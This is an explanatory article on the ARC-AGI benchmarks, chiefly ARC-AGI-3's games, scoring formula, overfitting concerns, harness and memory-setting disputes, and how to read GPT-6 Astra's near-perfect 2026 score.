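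Chollet argued in December 2024 that an ordinary language model stores millions of small procedures, fetches the one that best fits a prompt, and fails when none fits. A reasoning model can try out combinations of procedures, look for mistakes and start again. This recombination is what the Foundation means by "non-zero fluid intelligence". A weakness in the argument is that reasoning models also get extra training on worked solutions. If those include ARC puzzles, comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones can't separate the effect of recombination from the effect of that training.

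Poetiq's work with Gemini 3 Pro avoids that problem. Poetiq left the model unchanged and built a harness that made it propose, check and revise its answers. The score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $31. The model's knowledge of ARC was the same in both runs, so the extra 23 points came from using that knowledge more thoroughly. Some of the credit belongs to the designers of the harness, which the Foundation describes as specific to this kind of task.

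According to the Foundation, reasoning models can automate a domain when the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and something can check the answers. Jeremy Berman reached a similar view after building a system that scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. He wrote in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that language models struggle to reason about things they weren't trained on, but that they were improving fast.

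The Foundation contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is "not bound by domain knowledge". That is too strong as a general statement, since a good lawyer may reason badly about a broken engine. It is more defensible for ARC, where a person needs little beyond Core Knowledge. A model that depends on knowledge can still do original work. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team gave the example of the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematics meets both conditions, since it has a vast written record and computers can check formal proofs, and the result was still new.

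If the Foundation is right, practice and reasoning each make the other more effective. Knowing ARC's typical rules helped GPT-4o little because it could not recombine them, but it might greatly help a model that can. Subtracting the same number of points from every model's score would then not correct for practice. The April paper advises designers to make hidden tasks out-of-distribution, so that practice on the public ones helps less.

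## ARC-AGI-3 and the attempt to test on unfamiliar problems

The Foundation followed its own advice in ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The new version replaces static puzzles with short games, and its designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Someone who has studied every public game should still have to work out most of a hidden game while playing it.

### Games without instructions

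Each game runs on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a public game called cd82, in which one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a target in the top-left corner.

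The games again require only Core Knowledge. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resembling existing video games. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

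The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's paper on it. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics and have little overlap with the public ones.

### Preparing for one game or for all of them

The paper distinguishes two ways to get a misleadingly high score:

- **Task-specific overfitting** occurs when developers build or train a system with knowledge of particular public games and then test it on those same games. To show how easy this is, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. It keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.
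- **Domain-specific overfitting** occurs when developers prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. They might train a model on many synthetic lookalikes, or write a harness that contains strategies for this kind of game.

Domain-specific overfitting is close to what the 2025 report calls knowledge overfitting, but it also covers software that people write around a model. It can raise scores even on games that no one outside the Foundation has seen. ARC Prize's announcement of its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize says "these games can't be memorized" because of the hidden set. The hidden set is a good defense against task-specific overfitting, but to limit domain-specific overfitting, the Foundation has to rely on the differences between the public and hidden games.

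Those differences are limited because all the games share a grid, a small set of controls and a short list of permitted concepts. A model trained on enough similar games could learn to try each key once, note which objects respond and treat a small pattern in a corner as a possible target. Those habits would help in many games with new rules.

The 2026 prize competition suggests that preparing for ARC-AGI-3 can raise scores substantially, even on unfamiliar private games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. Entrants build their programs for this benchmark, which exactly fits the paper's definition of domain-specific overfitting.

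### Counting moves

The Foundation scores a level by comparing the number of actions the model took with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. If the human number is *h* and the model's is *a*, the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25%. Without squaring, the score would be 50%, which the Foundation considered too generous to a model that wastes actions. A model that takes fewer actions than people can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, but its score for the whole game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth one third.

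The scoring is harsh, but the scores at launch were poor even allowing for that. A model that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and completed no later levels would score 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in March 2026, scored 0.5%.

A score of 100% is also more than most people would get, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

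### The harness experiment

At launch, the Foundation used the same short prompt to tell every model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. It rejected specialized harnesses for official scores, partly because of an experiment in which it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The Foundation then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see.

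The results were usually very good or very bad. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without it. The Foundation inferred that the models could read the grids and use the controls well enough, since the right handcrafted strategy was enough for Opus to succeed on TR87. It also inferred that gains from a harness do not carry over to games its designers have not seen.

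The TR87 result supports the first inference for that game, because a model that could not read the grid would not have scored 97.1%. It is weak evidence about BP35, where a failure to see what was on the screen could still have been the problem.

The second inference is weaker. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked on, so the 97.1% seems to show a harness carrying over to an unseen game, although BP35 shows that this did not always happen. The two results support a more modest claim, that a handcrafted harness helps with some unfamiliar games and not others. That is still a good reason to exclude such harnesses when comparing models, since nobody could tell how much of a score came from the people who wrote them.

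### Mistaking new games for old ones

In May 2026 the Foundation published an analysis of 160 replays and reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. Coding assistants compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which depends on combinations of keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout. It wasted its moves testing rules that ls20 does not have, and scored 0%.

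Gemini 3 correctly recalled ARC's colour code in its trace, whereas the models in these traces recalled the wrong game. One would expect this from models trained on a lot of material about video games but little about games like these. It is therefore some evidence that the low scores in spring 2026 came from a test that models had not been trained for.

The analysis does not show how many points the models lost because of mistaken analogies. According to ARC Prize, a different failure was more common: a model would identify what a key did but never work out how to use that effect to win. Models also sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character, then failed the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes. The analysis also relied on a special test mode for GPT-5.5's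 reasoning, because the model did not return its traces in the ordinary runs.

### From below 1% to 100%

The scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
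| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores in the standard column were not all obtained with the same prompt. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes from turn to turn. The Foundation did not retest the six earlier models, because doing so would have cost about $40,000. Some of the improvement after March may therefore come from the new prompt, though the next model, Opus 4.8, still scored only 1.5%.

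For a while, models that scored high on the older puzzles scored very low on the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's table of results shows an even sharper contrast between two models from autumn 2026. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Knowledge overfitting on the older puzzles would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in memory or exploration, which the games require and the static puzzles do not. The table also does not list which harness each model used.

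### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI argued in July that the official harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to interpret the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

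Bigio and Sanders changed two settings. One kept Sol's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting it off. With these changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about one sixth as much text.

Neither setting gives a model any information about ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products, so they differ from the handcrafted strategies that the Foundation wanted to exclude. Human testers also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But each company's memory system works differently, so comparing models that use their own systems also partly measures differences between those systems.

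The Foundation decided in September to report results under two conditions, a standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the memory features designed by the model's maker. The Foundation says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, but it considers how models perform with the adapter a separate and legitimate question.

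OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which is true only with the adapter. But *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help with its memory and reached only 38.3%, though that score was on the public games, so most of Astra's lead over it must come from the model.

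Preserved reasoning may not be the main reason the adapter helps. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, up from 35.2% under the standard harness. If that setting turns off private reasoning, there was little of it to preserve, and most of the gain probably came from better handling of the game's history.

A more elaborate harness can raise a weaker model's score much more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier play, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way, with no change to the model. The result comes from the public games, and the team reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Even so, it suggests that Sol could already do much of the reasoning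 these games need, and that its 7.8% score was a poor measure of that ability.

### Which games are harder?

In the April paper, the Foundation described the public games as "materially easier" than the private ones for both people and AI. By November, however, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* described the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, and the Foundation expected systems to score higher on the semi-private set. When the Foundation verifies an outside system, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points in either direction.

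The policy gives no reason for the reversal. The Foundation may have changed its mind after seeing how stronger models performed, it may have changed the games, or one of the statements may be a mistake. GPT-5.6's scores fit the April account, since it got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones under the official harness. But each public game is worth four points, so luck on one or two games could have produced the gap.

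Whether the public or hidden games are harder matters because the Foundation uses the gap between public and hidden scores to look for overfitting. Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games. If those games are five points easier for a model like Sol, difficulty explains nearly all of the gap. If they are five points harder, about 10 points need another explanation, and knowledge of the public games would be an obvious candidate.

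The limit is probably so wide because there are few games. Suppose a system plays half of all such games perfectly and scores zero on the rest. If the 25 public and 55 semi-private games were random draws from the same pool, its two scores would differ by more than 15 points about one time in five. A stricter limit would therefore exclude many legitimate systems. But a system that scored 14 points higher on the public games would pass the current limit, even though the policy is based on the expectation that systems will score lower on those games.

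### How the Foundation reads Astra's score

The Foundation's September post on GPT-6 Astra is enthusiastic. Astra, run with the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Chollet and Knoop reviewed the post before publication.

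The post does not accuse OpenAI of training on similar games or say that the Foundation looked for such training. According to an article that funkervogt reposted in the online forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, however, Chollet believes that OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models specifically for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate more. He called this "preemptive brute forcing". That is a stronger charge than the Foundation's own documents make, since they leave open whether the exposure was deliberate. Chollet does not appear to have made the same charge about Astra.

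The Foundation's best evidence that Astra was adapting during play is the notes Astra wrote. In one game, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of several moving parts and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". These details are specific to that game, so Astra must have worked them out while playing, though it could have picked up the habit of writing games in compact notation from practice on other games.

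Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, was also impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and complained that so little was known about how the system works. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether Astra trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

### Practice before the game begins

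Action efficiency counts only the experience a player needs inside a game, while Chollet's formula also includes earlier practice. Practice on similar games would tend to produce what the Foundation saw in Astra, because an experienced player wastes fewer moves finding out what the keys do and can recognize a likely goal sooner. Using half as many actions as people is therefore consistent with very good reasoning, a great deal of relevant practice, or some of each. Many human testers will also have played video games, but not thousands of games built to ARC-AGI-3's specifications.

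The training loop the Foundation described for the static puzzles could also work for ARC-AGI-3's games, because a computer can check whether a player has won. But good games would be harder to invent than grid puzzles. The Foundation's designers often found ideas harder to come up with than working code. Each practice game should also be less useful, because the hidden games have unusual mechanics.

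The Foundation says it will discount gains that come from targeting ARC-AGI-3 directly "to the extent possible". When testing a model like Astra, the Foundation can keep the hidden games secret, control the harness and read the replays, but it cannot inspect the model's training data.
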